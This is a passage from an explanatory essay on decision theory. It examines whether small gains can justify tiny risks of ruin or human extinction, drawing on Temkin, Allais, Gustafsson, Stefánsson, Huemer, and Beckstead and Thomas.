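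Near the bottom of the series, losing a dollar slightly raises a person's chance of going hungry or falling ill. A single dollar could decide whether the person survives, but nobody knows in advance which one, so each lost dollar only slightly worsens the person's prospects. Only someone who already thinks that no small gain is worth any increase in the risk of death would regard that as an infinite drop.

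### Replacing one prize with another

Substitution is more controversial than Temkin suggested. One objection draws on the philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Replacing one part with another that is equally good on its own might therefore change the value of the whole. A standard reply is that a lottery yields only one of its prizes, so the prizes can't affect each other as the parts of a whole can.

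The economist Maurice Allais gave a more specific reason for doubt in 1953. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, presents his example with the following prizes:

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Lottery 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

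Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, because it makes them millionaires for certain. Many of them also prefer lottery 4 to lottery 3, because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. But lotteries 1 and 2 have the same prize in the last column, and so do lotteries 3 and 4. In the other two columns, lottery 1 is identical to lottery 3, and lottery 2 to lottery 4. If the shared column makes no difference, as independence requires, anyone who prefers lottery 1 to lottery 2 should also prefer lottery 3 to lottery 4.

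Arrhenius and Rabinowicz adapt the example to substitution. Someone who values safety might regard $1,000 for certain as exactly as good as a 90% chance of $3,000. If the person will receive the chosen option only when a coin lands heads, substitution implies that the two are still equally good. Yet the person may now prefer to try for the $3,000, since neither option is safe any more. The possibility of winning nothing on tails affects how much the safety of the $1,000 on heads is worth, even though only one of these outcomes can occur.

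This kind of preference does little to block Temkin's argument. Allais's examples depend on a large gap between the best and worst prizes, such as $3,000 and nothing. The lottery that replaces c in the repaired proof also covers a wide range of outcomes, so the objection might apply there. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give another version in which each income is exchanged only for a lottery between the incomes one dollar above and below it. Exchanging $500,000 for a lottery between $500,001 and $499,999 gives up hardly any safety. They concede that these exchanges might also be faulty in a less noticeable way.

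Gustafsson also argues that people with Allais's preferences are irrational. The argument uses a money pump, a series of offers that leads people to pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they know all the offers in advance. Suppose someone prefers $1,100 for certain to a 90% chance of $3,000, but prefers the chance of $3,000 when both prizes depend on a coin landing heads. They hold a ticket that gives them a 90% chance of $3,000 if the coin lands heads. They know that if it does, someone will offer them $1,100 for that chance, and that they will accept.

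Keeping the ticket therefore amounts to a 50% chance of $1,100, which the person likes less than the ticket itself. So they would pay a small fee now to prevent the later exchange. They end up paying to keep a ticket they could have kept for free by turning down both offers.

A person could avoid the fee by deciding in advance to refuse the $1,100 and sticking to that decision. Gustafsson replies that once the coin has landed heads, refusing the money means choosing an option the person likes less, and that an earlier plan is no reason to do so. This reply will not convince people who think a sensible plan gives them a reason to follow it, but they would still need to explain why substitution should fail for two incomes that differ by only $2.

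### Giving up transitivity

Temkin has questioned transitivity for much of his career, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think his argument gives readers the impression that transitivity is to blame. They consider rejecting transitivity "a desperate measure" and do not discuss it further.

Gustafsson illustrates the problem with a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in each case prefers less sugar for their health. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer three. They start with a one-lump coffee and know that they will receive up to three offers. The first is to pay a little and keep the one-lump coffee. If they refuse, they can exchange it for a two-lump coffee, and if they refuse that, they can exchange it for a three-lump coffee.

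The person prefers three lumps to one, so they can see that they would accept the last offer. They would therefore accept the second offer, since they prefer two lumps to three. Refusing the first offer would leave them with two lumps. They would rather pay a little to have one, so they accept the first offer and pay for the coffee they already had.

A person who rejected transitivity at line 7 of the repaired proof would accept that b is exactly as good as (a, p, c), and that (a, p, c) is exactly as good as the long lottery that includes ruin, but would still prefer b to the long lottery. Adding one cent to every prize of (a, p, c) makes it slightly better than b, and adding two cents to every prize of the long lottery makes it slightly better than the improved (a, p, c). If the person still prefers b to the improved long lottery, their preferences form a cycle like the one with the coffee.

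Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, thinks that arguments from guaranteed losses fail, and defends transitivity differently. He uses a series of pains, also used by Temkin, that runs from torture down to a hangnail. At each step the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts much longer, and so seems worse overall. By transitivity, some number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture, which most people find hard to believe.

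Pummer argues that giving up transitivity would not avoid this conclusion. Suppose some period of pain is worse than two years of torture. If extra time can make up for a slight decrease in intensity, then a slightly milder pain that lasts long enough should also be worse than two years of torture. We can repeat this step until the pain is only that of a hangnail, without using transitivity. Pummer notes that Temkin takes no final position on whether to reject the principle.

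### The argument without substitution

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show something similar about Temkin's incomes. They give a second derivation that does not use substitution or the usual form of transitivity. It extends small-step continuity from outcomes to lotteries. If y is slightly worse than x and z is slightly worse than y, then some lottery between x and z is exactly as good as y, even if x, y or z is a lottery. It also assumes that if one thing is slightly worse than another, so is anything exactly as good as the first.

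The derivation uses the same five outcomes, now only slightly apart, and starts with the worst ones. By continuity, d is exactly as good as some lottery L between c and e. Since d is slightly worse than c, so is L. Since c is slightly worse than b, extended continuity applies to b, c and L, so c is exactly as good as some lottery M between b and L. M is therefore slightly worse than b. By the same reasoning, b is exactly as good as some lottery between a and M. That lottery includes a chance of e, as in line 7.

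This derivation works even for people with preferences like those in Allais's example. Such a person might think that replacing d with an equally good lottery makes the whole slightly worse. Substitution then fails, but a somewhat higher chance of the better prize would make up for the difference. Extended continuity requires only that some chance be high enough. Stefánsson, who rejects independence, makes a related argument from principles about trade-offs instead.

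Someone who refuses every risk of ruin could still reject the extension, because it applies to lotteries that contain a chance of ruin. But they would have to accept that some such lottery is as good as d and only slightly worse than c, while insisting that no chance of b, however high, justifies risking that lottery instead of keeping c. This nearly restates the original intuition, and it is hard to see what independent reason they could give for it.

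### Grains of sand

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz conclude that the best response is to reject small-step continuity. They compare it to a premise in the paradox of the heap, that removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else. This premise seems true, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* explains, applying it repeatedly to a heap of a million grains leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

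On their view, the series also crosses a border between satisfactory and unsatisfactory incomes. Suppose for simplicity that $40,000 is the lowest satisfactory income. Someone who has it could refuse any risk of dropping to $39,999 for a chance of $40,001, because they care about leading at least a satisfactory life. In that case small-step continuity fails for these three incomes, and the proof breaks down. In reality nobody can say exactly where the border lies, so nobody can point to a step at which continuity clearly fails. It therefore seems to hold everywhere.

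Arrhenius and Rabinowicz mention supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that makes this more precise. According to the theory, a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the border. If continuity fails somewhere in the series wherever the border is acceptably drawn, then it is true that continuity fails somewhere. But the place changes with the border, so it is not true of any particular step that continuity fails there.

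Critics of the comparison point out that the paradox of the heap is about whether a single description, such as "heap", applies at each step, whereas arguments like Temkin's compare one option with another. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, shows that a series of comparisons can go wrong in exactly the way that the paradox does. He says that one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. In a series of pleasures, each slightly less intense than the last but twice as long, each seems to outdo the one before. But the series ends with a barely noticeable pleasure, which can't outdo an ecstatic one because it is never ecstatic. The mistake must come where the pleasures stop being ecstatic, and that point is vague.

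But in this example the definition of "outdoes" gives the border its importance. If a pleasure is not ecstatic, no increase in its total intensity can make it outdo one that is. To diagnose Temkin's argument in the same way, one would need to show that a satisfactory income has this kind of importance for rational choice, and the vagueness of the word "satisfactory" doesn't show that.

### How much weight can the border bear?

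A border can matter a great deal without making continuity fail. Suppose someone regards dropping below $40,000 as equivalent to losing a further $10,000. At an income of $40,000, they would refuse an even chance of gaining or losing a dollar. But they would accept a one-in-20,000 risk of dropping to $39,999 in order to gain a dollar, since the break-even risk is one in 10,002. At an income of $1,000,000, the border only lowers the risk of ruin they should accept for a dollar from one in 1,000,001 to one in 1,010,001. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the steps, so even a very large drop at the border would not block it unless it made the person refuse every risk of crossing the border.

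That would lead to strange behaviour. Suppose the person is due to receive $40,001, with a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting $39,999 instead. Because they prefer $40,000 for certain to any such lottery, they would pay 50 cents to remove the risk, which leaves them with $40,000.50. They would pay the same 50 cents if the risk were one in a trillion trillion, although the most they could lose is $2.

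Gustafsson uses choices of this kind to argue for continuity in general. His example is someone who won't accept any chance of sudden death to get a second candy bar. Such a person will pay a fixed amount to remove a risk, however close to zero it is. He concedes that this is only "almost" a money pump, because the person gets something in return, and that the principle behind it may be less compelling than the one behind ordinary money pumps. Paying to remove a risk of death may seem reasonable, but paying 50 cents to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing $2 is much harder to defend.

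Arrhenius and Rabinowicz anticipate part of this objection. They admit that it may seem irrational to care so much about a border when the outcomes on either side are almost the same. They reply that people may judge outcomes by category, as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, as well as by how much better one is than another. This reasonably explains why someone might be cautious near the border, but not why the category should outweigh everything else, especially when a life on $39,999 is almost exactly like a life on $40,000. Pummer makes a similar complaint about pain. He argues that letting one slight decrease in intensity outweigh any increase in duration would be an implausible "fanaticism about slight differences".

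The border also has to appear in every series of this kind. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept that Temkin needs continuity to hold throughout just one series that runs from a satisfactory outcome to a disaster. A person who prefers more income to less but draws no line between enough and too little could provide such a series. That person might still feel that a dollar is not worth any risk of ruin, but would have no border to explain where continuity fails.

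The two arguments also differ in whether their conclusions are disputed. Everyone agrees that a single grain of sand is not a heap, so we know that the paradox contains a mistake before we find it. Thomas likewise assumes that the conclusions of the arguments he discusses are unacceptable, since otherwise there would be nothing for vagueness to explain. But defenders and critics of continuity disagree about whether it is unacceptable to run a one-in-two-million risk of ruin for a dollar. Defenders can accept that risk and keep small-step continuity, so the comparison with the heap gives them no reason to change their minds.

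## One extra minute of life against the end of humanity

Temkin's series of incomes ends in the ruin of one person. Stefánsson asks the same question about everyone. He imagines a planner who compares three outcomes for a whole society:

- **A:** a fantastic society in which one person lives an additional minute of happy life.
- **B:** the same society without the extra minute.
- **C:** an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

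The planner chooses between B for certain and a lottery that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. If continuity holds, the lottery is exactly as good as B for some p above zero, and any smaller risk of C is worth taking for the extra minute of life.

That p would be extremely small. Suppose we count only the remaining lives of 8 billion people, at 40 years each, and value every minute equally. The catastrophe would then destroy about 170 quadrillion minutes of life, so the break-even risk is about one in 170 quadrillion. Counting future generations would make it much lower. The example tests whether a rational planner could refuse the extra minute however small the risk. It can't guide policy, because no planner could show that a real policy carries so small a risk.

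Some people who worry about extinction would refuse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Stefánsson points out that this rule violates continuity, because every lottery between A and C lowers that probability, so the rule favours B. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, but anyone who followed it strictly would hold the anti-continuity judgement about humanity.

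Stefánsson asks whether a rational person may hold that judgement. He considers a planner who, when nothing is uncertain, wants as much as possible of some smoothly varying quantity such as social welfare. This preference doesn't commit the planner to continuity, which is about lotteries, so Stefánsson looks for further principles that such a planner would find hard to deny.

### Continuity without independence

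Jensen derived the full continuity axiom from small steps by using independence, which lets a person ignore whatever two lotteries have in common. Stefánsson does not use independence because he thinks there are separate reasons to reject it, which he and Richard Bradley set out in 2015.

A planner might violate independence by insisting on a guarantee that humanity survives, yet accepting slightly more danger in return for a better society when survival is already in doubt. This planner values the guarantee the way people with Allais's preferences value certain wealth. A proof that assumes independence gives this planner no reason to accept continuity.

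Stefánsson keeps transitivity and continuity between neighbouring outcomes, and adds two assumptions about lotteries with two prizes:

- **Downward trade-off:** if the worse prize becomes one step worse, some higher chance of the better prize exactly makes up for it.
- **Upward trade-off:** if the better prize becomes one step better, some lower chance of it leaves the lottery exactly as good as before.

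In both cases the chances stay strictly between 0 and 1. The original article stated the assumptions only for three neighbouring outcomes, which is too narrow for the proof, and Stefánsson published a correction in 2023.

To see how the proof works, take five outcomes worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to a planner who ranks lotteries by expected value. Getting 4 for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of 5 or 3. If the worse prize drops from 3 to 2, the chance of 5 has to rise to 2/3 to keep the lottery as good as 4. If it drops again to 1, the chance of 5 has to rise to 3/4. By transitivity, 4 for certain is as good as a 3/4 chance of the best outcome and a 1/4 chance of the worst.

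Other planners might demand much higher chances at each step. The assumptions guarantee only that some chance below 1 is high enough, so some risk of the worst outcome always remains, however long the series is. The planner gives up the second-best outcome for a lottery between the best and the worst, which already contradicts the anti-continuity judgement. Adding the upward trade-off yields the full axiom, because the better prize can then also rise step by step.

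A planner who wants to resist the conclusion must do so at the last downward step, where the worse prize changes from the second-worst outcome to catastrophe. The planner must claim that no increase in the chance of the best outcome, short of certainty, could make up for this change. Stefánsson finds this claim hard to believe if neighbouring outcomes differ only slightly.

One might object that the last step is not tiny. A society can shrink gradually, but once too few people are left for it to recover, all later generations are lost together. That threshold is more natural than the one between satisfactory and unsatisfactory incomes. But as with incomes, a larger increase in the chance of the best outcome seems enough to compensate for a large but finite drop.

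### Ten outcomes and one catastrophe

Stefánsson then asks how far the assumptions must be weakened before the planner can refuse. He separates catastrophic outcomes from the rest and allows the border between them to be fuzzy. Continuity between neighbours now applies only when none of the three outcomes is catastrophic. He also restricts the downward trade-off to cases in which the worse prize does not become catastrophic, because otherwise the argument could still move from non-catastrophic outcomes to catastrophic ones.

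He also proposes a condition for catastrophes, called distance continuity. Under this condition, a non-catastrophic outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between a better outcome and a catastrophe if and only if the better outcome is far enough above the first. He measures the distance by counting the steps between the two outcomes and dividing by the total number of outcomes.

His illustration has ten outcomes, numbered from worst to best, and only the first is catastrophic. The distance threshold is 0.7, so an improvement must cover at least seven steps to justify any risk of catastrophe. Only three do: 2 to 9, 2 to 10, and 3 to 10. If the extra minute is the step from 9 to 10, the planner can refuse to accept any risk of catastrophe for it. Ordinary continuity still holds among outcomes 2 to 10.

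A simple ranking satisfies all these conditions. The outcomes are worth 1 to 10, and an option's score is its expected value, minus 6 if it carries any chance of catastrophe. A planner at outcome 2 then accepts no risk of catastrophe to reach outcome 8, but any risk below one in eight to reach outcome 9. The acceptable risk jumps this abruptly because there are only ten outcomes. With thousands of outcomes, it could start near zero and rise gradually, as it does under Chichilnisky's criterion.

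Stefánsson has two reservations. Counting steps may be a poor measure of distance if some steps are larger than others. More importantly, people who hold the anti-continuity judgement may not accept distance continuity. They may think that any chance of catastrophe is worse than a good enough status quo, however large the possible improvement. He finds this view "too extreme", but concedes that it may explain the judgement.

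A further difficulty is that he leaves the upward trade-off unrestricted, so it also applies when the worse prize is catastrophe. Suppose that humanity already faces a 1% risk of catastrophe whatever the planner does. Under the trade-off, a society one step better, with a somewhat lower chance of surviving to enjoy it, is exactly as good as the present prospect. The planner should therefore accept some added risk of catastrophe to improve society by a single step.

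In the simple ranking, both options now lose 6, so the penalty makes no difference. To move from outcome 9 to outcome 10, the planner accepts any added risk below 11 percentage points, just as expected value recommends. The weakened conditions thus support refusal when declining is perfectly safe, which it never is for humanity. Someone who wants to refuse every increase in the risk needs a different theory.

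### Infinite badness and lexical priority

Treating catastrophe as infinitely bad, the simplest alternative, would make every option with any chance of catastrophe equally bad, as with the pills. A planner would then have no reason to reduce the probability of extinction from 20% to one in 100 million.

Lexical priority avoids this result. Nakamura credits Hausner (1954) with the first lexical extension of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Each outcome receives a list of utilities, and each number on the list matters only if the expected values of the earlier ones are tied. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith describes a doctor choosing among three medicines for an otherwise fatal disease. All three cure it, but their risks of a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If the first number on the list is −1 for death and 0 for survival, the medicines have expected values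 of −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the third is best.

Hausner's theory gives up continuity and keeps independence, the reverse of Stefánsson's approach. Because it keeps independence, it treats an added risk of catastrophe the same whether or not there is already some danger. The ranking into levels can also come from the preferences themselves. Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) sorts differences in value into classes, which account for the levels.

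Mathematicians call utilities of this kind non-Archimedean. According to *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, they can be lists compared place by place, or numbers from a system that includes infinite quantities, such as the hyperreals. In the ordinary real numbers, adding any positive amount to itself enough times will exceed any other amount. But if an extra minute is worth 1 and humanity's survival is worth an infinite hyperreal number H, no finite number of minutes adds up to H. Multiplying plain infinity by any positive probability just gives infinity again, whereas 0.2 × H is greater than 0.01 × H. Even a trillionth of H is still infinite, though, so it outweighs any finite benefit.

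Hammond's theory of infinitesimal probabilities is also non-Archimedean, but it doesn't support refusing the trade. He developed it for game theory, where players may need to reason about a move they are sure their opponent won't make. The theory assigns such a move an infinitesimal probability, so its consequences matter only when the options are tied on everything more likely.

An extinction with infinitesimal probability would therefore be compared last, whereas lexical priority for survival puts extinction first. For risks with known, real-valued probabilities, Hammond sees no good reason to depart from classical expected utility theory, and he assumes ordinary continuity. His theory would therefore require the planner to accept extinction risk in exchange for the extra minute if its real-valued probability were small enough.

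### One chance in a trillion

Suppose that a planner who gives lexical priority to avoiding catastrophe has two options:

| | Probability of catastrophe | Healthy years gained if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.001 | none |
| Option 2 | 0.001000000001 | 80 billion |

Option 2 gives each of 8 billion people ten more years of healthy life and raises the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion. In lexical form, option 1 scores (−0.001, 0) and option 2 scores (−0.001000000001, 79.9 billion), since people gain the years only if humanity survives. The planner chooses option 1 because its first number is higher, and never compares the second numbers. The choice would be the same if each person gained a thousand years. Under ordinary expected value, option 2 is better unless the catastrophe is at least about a trillion times as bad as those 80 billion years are good.

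Lexical rankings look least plausible when the first value comes in degrees, because then a tiny loss of it outweighs any amount of everything else. Humanity either survives or doesn't, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz observe that restricting the first value to 1 or 0 in this way helps only when outcomes are certain. The expected value of a lottery can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a tiny drop in the probability of survival would still outweigh any amount of everything else.

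Almost all real decisions involve such small differences in the probability of catastrophe. Ranking immortality above socks had the same problem. A new railway, a tax cut or a school lunch programme changes who meets whom, what people invent and how governments behave, so it almost certainly changes the probability of catastrophe by some minute amount. Health, freedom and happiness would still matter as means, because a healthy and contented population may be better at avoiding disaster, but their value for their own sake would almost never determine which option is better.

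Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows that the same thing happens with other values. He considers the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, outweigh any quantity of lesser goods. Almost anyone has a tiny chance of producing a masterpiece if given training and money. So if every chance counts, all charitable donations should go to art, and none to people whose lives are barely worth living. Governments might also have to spend all their money on art and the services artists depend on, such as police and roads.

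The alternatives Huemer considers are not much better. If the priority applies only when a loss is certain, it almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. Stefánsson's weakened conditions have a similar problem, since they protect humanity only when it is completely safe to begin with. If the priority applies only above some cut-off probability, acts that are each permissible can be impermissible together, and this problem becomes severe when someone faces the same trade many times.

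### Could other goods still decide?

One way to keep an absolute priority from overriding all other goods is to narrow what it covers. Huemer discusses a rule that absolutely forbids intentional harm to innocent people but not harm that someone merely foresees. Most acts involve no such intention, so the rule leaves room for other goods. A similar rule might absolutely forbid aiming at human extinction. That rule is sensible enough, but it doesn't help with the extra minute, because the planner doesn't intend the catastrophe and accepts it only as a possible side effect.

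*VNM expected utility theory* suggests limiting the context instead. It interprets indifference between two things as meaning only that a person doesn't care enough about the difference to sacrifice the likelihood of something important. In a context that includes only minor things, the same person can have ordinary preferences about them. A planner could then compare bus timetables without considering extinction. This describes how people make decisions, but the planner still needs a reason to leave extinction out. The obvious reason is that a bus timetable hardly affects the risk of extinction, but someone who gives extinction lexical priority can't dismiss an effect because it is small.

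#### Incomparable options

A planner might also reject the assumption that any two options can be compared. Perhaps the fantastic society for certain and the lottery with the extra minute are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Then no lottery has to be exactly as good as B, and continuity fails without assuming that any outcome is infinitely bad. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* includes a version for incomplete preferences, so such preferences are mathematically possible.

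How much this achieves depends on how far the incomparability extends. If it covers only a middle range of risks, then below that range the lottery is better than B, and the planner should still accept a small enough risk. If it extends down to zero, the planner may refuse at every probability, but may also accept, because incomparability doesn't make B better. So it doesn't support the view that gambling with humanity for one minute would be wrong.

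#### Imprecise probabilities

Nobody can measure a change of one in a trillion in the probability of extinction. Suppose the planner knows only that option 2 raises or lowers the risk by at most one in a trillion. A natural rule is to call one option better only if it is better on every estimate in that range. On the lower estimates option 2 is both safer and more beneficial, but on the higher ones option 1 is still better because it is safer. Neither option is better overall, so the planner is no longer barred from choosing option 2, but may still turn down ten healthy years for everyone on earth just because the effect on extinction is unclear.

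The planner could go further and treat two risks as tied whenever the ranges of estimates overlap, letting other goods decide. Suppose three policies have risks, in trillionths, of between 1 and 3, between 2 and 5, and between 4 and 6, and the riskier policies are better in every other way. The second policy beats the first and the third beats the second, because their ranges overlap. But the first beats the third, because it is definitely safer. The planner then has cyclic preferences, like Gustafsson's coffee drinker, and can be exploited in the same way.

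#### Effects that cancel

For many everyday acts, a planner has no more reason to expect the risk of catastrophe to rise than to fall. Moving a bus stop could, through a long chain of accidents, cause a catastrophe or prevent one. If the two possibilities are equally likely and equally large, the expected change is zero. The first numbers on the list are then tied, and the planner can choose by passengers' convenience. This is the most promising reply, because it needs no cut-off and doesn't make the planner's preferences cyclic.

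The reply works only if the cancellation is exact. We usually have some evidence, however weak, about the effects of large policies. Economic growth, for example, may pay for better protection against pandemics, but it may also speed up the development of dangerous technology. Such effects are very unlikely to balance exactly.

Suppose an act has a 50.0001% chance of raising the risk by one in a trillion, and otherwise lowers it by the same amount. The expected increase in risk is then two in a billion billion. Under lexical priority, this increase rules out the act, whatever its benefits.

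Huemer recommends giving the most important values a large but finite weight, and multiplying that weight by the probability that they are at stake. A planner who does this can approve the act unless the harm of the catastrophe is more than about half a billion billion times the benefit of the act. But the planner has then accepted continuity, which means accepting some risk of extinction for one more minute of happy life.

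## Repeated trades on a deathbed

A person who accepts continuity will run some small risks of disaster for the sake of small gains. This may seem harmless in a single choice, but the choice can be repeated. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed who receives a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. There is no afterlife, so the alternative is death. The devil then offers to exchange the ticket for one that gives 10 years but works only with probability 0.999. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and the next 1,000 years with probability 0.999^3. Each trade makes the promised life ten times as long and lowers the chance of getting it by a tenth of a percent.

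| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | about 90% |
| 693 | 10^693 | just under 50% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about one in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about one in 5 × 10^21 |

The person in the story accepts 50,000 trades within an hour and dies that night.

It is hard to say which trade was the mistake. If every year of life is equally valuable, the person stands to gain nine times as much as they could lose in each trade, so the trade is worth making at any risk below 90%. The actual risk is only 0.1%. Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so under expected value theory the person should make all 50,000 trades, and the last ticket is far better than the first.

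Temkin's series of incomes also led to an unwelcome conclusion by small steps, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz replied that the series must cross a border between satisfactory and unsatisfactory incomes. That reply is harder to give here, because each step slightly changes a probability rather than an income. Beckstead and Thomas observe that there is no natural threshold between high and low probabilities.

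### Three ways to respond

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** even the tiniest chance of a large enough finite payoff is better than any given payoff for certain, as in the converse claim discussed earlier.
- **Timidity:** sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight drop in its probability. This remains true however strictly one defines "slight".
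- **Non-transitivity:** the ranking of prospects violates transitivity.

The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, then for any ticket, a slightly less likely ticket is better if its payoff is large enough. A finite number of these slight drops can lower the probability from 1 to any positive level. If the ranking is transitive, the last ticket in the chain is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

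Someone who gives up transitivity can accept every trade and still prefer the original ticket to the final one. But the devil could then charge them a small fee to return to the original ticket and start again, so they would lose money, as Gustafsson's coffee drinker does.

Reckless theories have a different problem. Under a reckless theory, one can choose a series of payoffs that grow so quickly that a 1/2 chance of the first is better than some starting payoff for certain, a 1/4 chance of the second is better than the first for certain, a 1/8 chance of the third is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that pays the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on without end is then better than any of its possible payoffs. This is a general form of the St Petersburg gamble. Whatever the person wins, they would give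 it up to play again. So if they hold one such gamble and could exchange it for another just like it, they know they will wish they had, however theirs turns out, even though the two gambles are equally good.

A reckless person also has to prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to every finite payoff, if infinite payoffs are better than finite ones. If the devil offered them a one in 10^100 chance of endless happy life, they would give up a trillion guaranteed years for it. Beckstead and Thomas describe a future civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and is nearly sure that infinite value is impossible. It could use its resources to build a utopia, but would probably spend almost all of them looking for a way to achieve infinite value, and wouldn't stop until it was certain there was none.

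Beckstead and Thomas concede that our intuitions about such cases may mislead us. People struggle to imagine immense payoffs, and in real life anyone offered the devil's deal would suspect a trick or a hallucination. This may explain some of our reluctance to accept the last ticket. But the violation of dominance in the St Petersburg case doesn't depend on how well we can imagine large numbers.

### A ceiling on the value of life

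Under expected utility theory, timidity is equivalent to an upper limit on utility. Such a limit stops the chain of trades. Suppose, for example, that x years of happy life have a utility of x/(x + 100). The limit is then 1, and a life of 100 years has a utility of 0.5. The person accepts a trade from x years to 10x years when 0.999 times the utility of 10x years is greater than the utility of x years.

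This person accepts the first five trades, which leaves them with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. Those years have a utility of 0.999001 if the ticket works. The sixth trade would multiply the length by ten again, but even an endless life would have a utility of at most 1, so a 99.9% chance of it would be worth at most 0.999. That is less than 0.999001, so the person keeps the fifth ticket, however long the extension offered.

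They are still willing to run smaller risks. They would accept a risk of up to about 0.09% to go from 100,000 years to a million, but only about one in 11 billion to go from a trillion years to ten trillion. As in the earlier example with a ceiling, the acceptable risk never reaches zero, so this person satisfies continuity without trading all the way to the devil's last ticket.

Beckstead and Thomas mention the philosopher Bernard Williams as a classic defender of the view that extra years have limited value, though they are sceptical of it. A limit on value is even harder to accept for other goods. If the devil's tickets saved strangers' lives instead of extending one life, it would be strange for the billionth person saved to count for less than the first.

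Strange choices follow even when only one person's life is at stake. Suppose that 10 billion happy years would bring someone extremely close to the ceiling, and that they must choose between two bets on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Bet 2 | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The extra years in bet 2 add almost nothing, so the person takes bet 1 to avoid a single second of misery. The probabilities in this example are ordinary, so the problem can't be that people misjudge tiny probabilities.

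A ceiling on value can also favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost sure that life was just as good in the past. Someone there can either modestly benefit everyone alive if the historians are right, or benefit a few people if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. If the historians are right, the world is already close to the ceiling, so helping everyone adds almost nothing, and the better option may be to help a few people in the unlikely case.

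If there were a limit to how bad things could get, the worst disasters would all be nearly equally bad. Someone close to that limit would prefer a chance of vast suffering to a slightly higher chance of far less suffering. Beckstead and Thomas find this form of timidity especially implausible because it means gambling with the worst outcomes, where most people would be most careful.

### Small risks that add up

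The devil's trades are dangerous because 50,000 small risks add up to near-certain death. Small risks can also add up in more ordinary offers. A person who takes a one-in-a-million risk of death a million times has a 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 chance of dying, or about 63%, if the risks are independent, even though no single risk seemed worth worrying about.

This doesn't show that they should have refused every offer. Suppose that their life as it stands is worth 10 million units to them and that death is worth 0. They will receive up to a million offers, each of which adds 20 units to the value of their life and carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. The first offer has an expected cost of 10 units, so it is a good one. Their options include the following:

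| Offers accepted | Chance of death | Value if they survive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 500,000 | 39% | 20 million | 12.1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 30 million | 11.0 million |

Accepting every offer is better in expectation than accepting none, but stopping halfway is better still, because each gain gives the person more to lose. At the start, a gain of 20 units justifies a risk of about two in a million. After 500,000 offers, their life is worth twice as much, so the same gain justifies a risk of only about one in a million, which is the risk each offer carries. If they continued to the end, it would justify only about two in three million.

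The stake rises in this way only if death destroys the earlier gains. If each offer brought an immediate pleasure, such as a good meal, a later death would not take that pleasure away. The stake would stay at 10 million units or less, and all one million offers would be worth accepting.

A person who refuses every offer is safe but gives up a great deal. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz pointed out that refusing one small risk can be reasonable even if refusing all of them would be a bad policy. That is little help to someone who knows a million offers are coming. They could accept only some, but the offers are equally good at the start, so they would need a reason to refuse the first one. Someone who finds a 39% chance of death too high can choose a more cautious utility function and stop earlier. They would still accept some offers if the gains were large enough relative to the risks.

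If every year is equally valuable, the person on the deathbed keeps trading even as they have more to lose. Each ticket gives them ten times as much to lose, but the next trade also offers ten times as large a gain, so the break-even risk stays at 90%. If the devil added only 10 years at each trade, the person would stop after 999 trades. They would then have a 37% chance of living 9,991 years, and another 10 years would no longer be worth a 0.1% risk of losing all 9,991.

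### Ignoring small probabilities

Some philosophers would treat any probability below a certain cut-off as zero. Beckstead and Thomas trace this idea to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, and name Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton as recent supporters. Its main attraction is that it deals with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward later. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, even a minute chance that it is true outweighs the loss of the wallet. According to *Summary*, a forum post about work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, discounting small probabilities protects people from such cases.

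A cut-off gives the person on the deathbed much less protection. If they ignore probabilities below one in a million, they still accept the first 13,808 trades, by which point their chance of survival is barely above one in a million and they almost certainly die that night. A cut-off high enough to stop them early, such as one in ten, would also require them to ignore many ordinary dangers.

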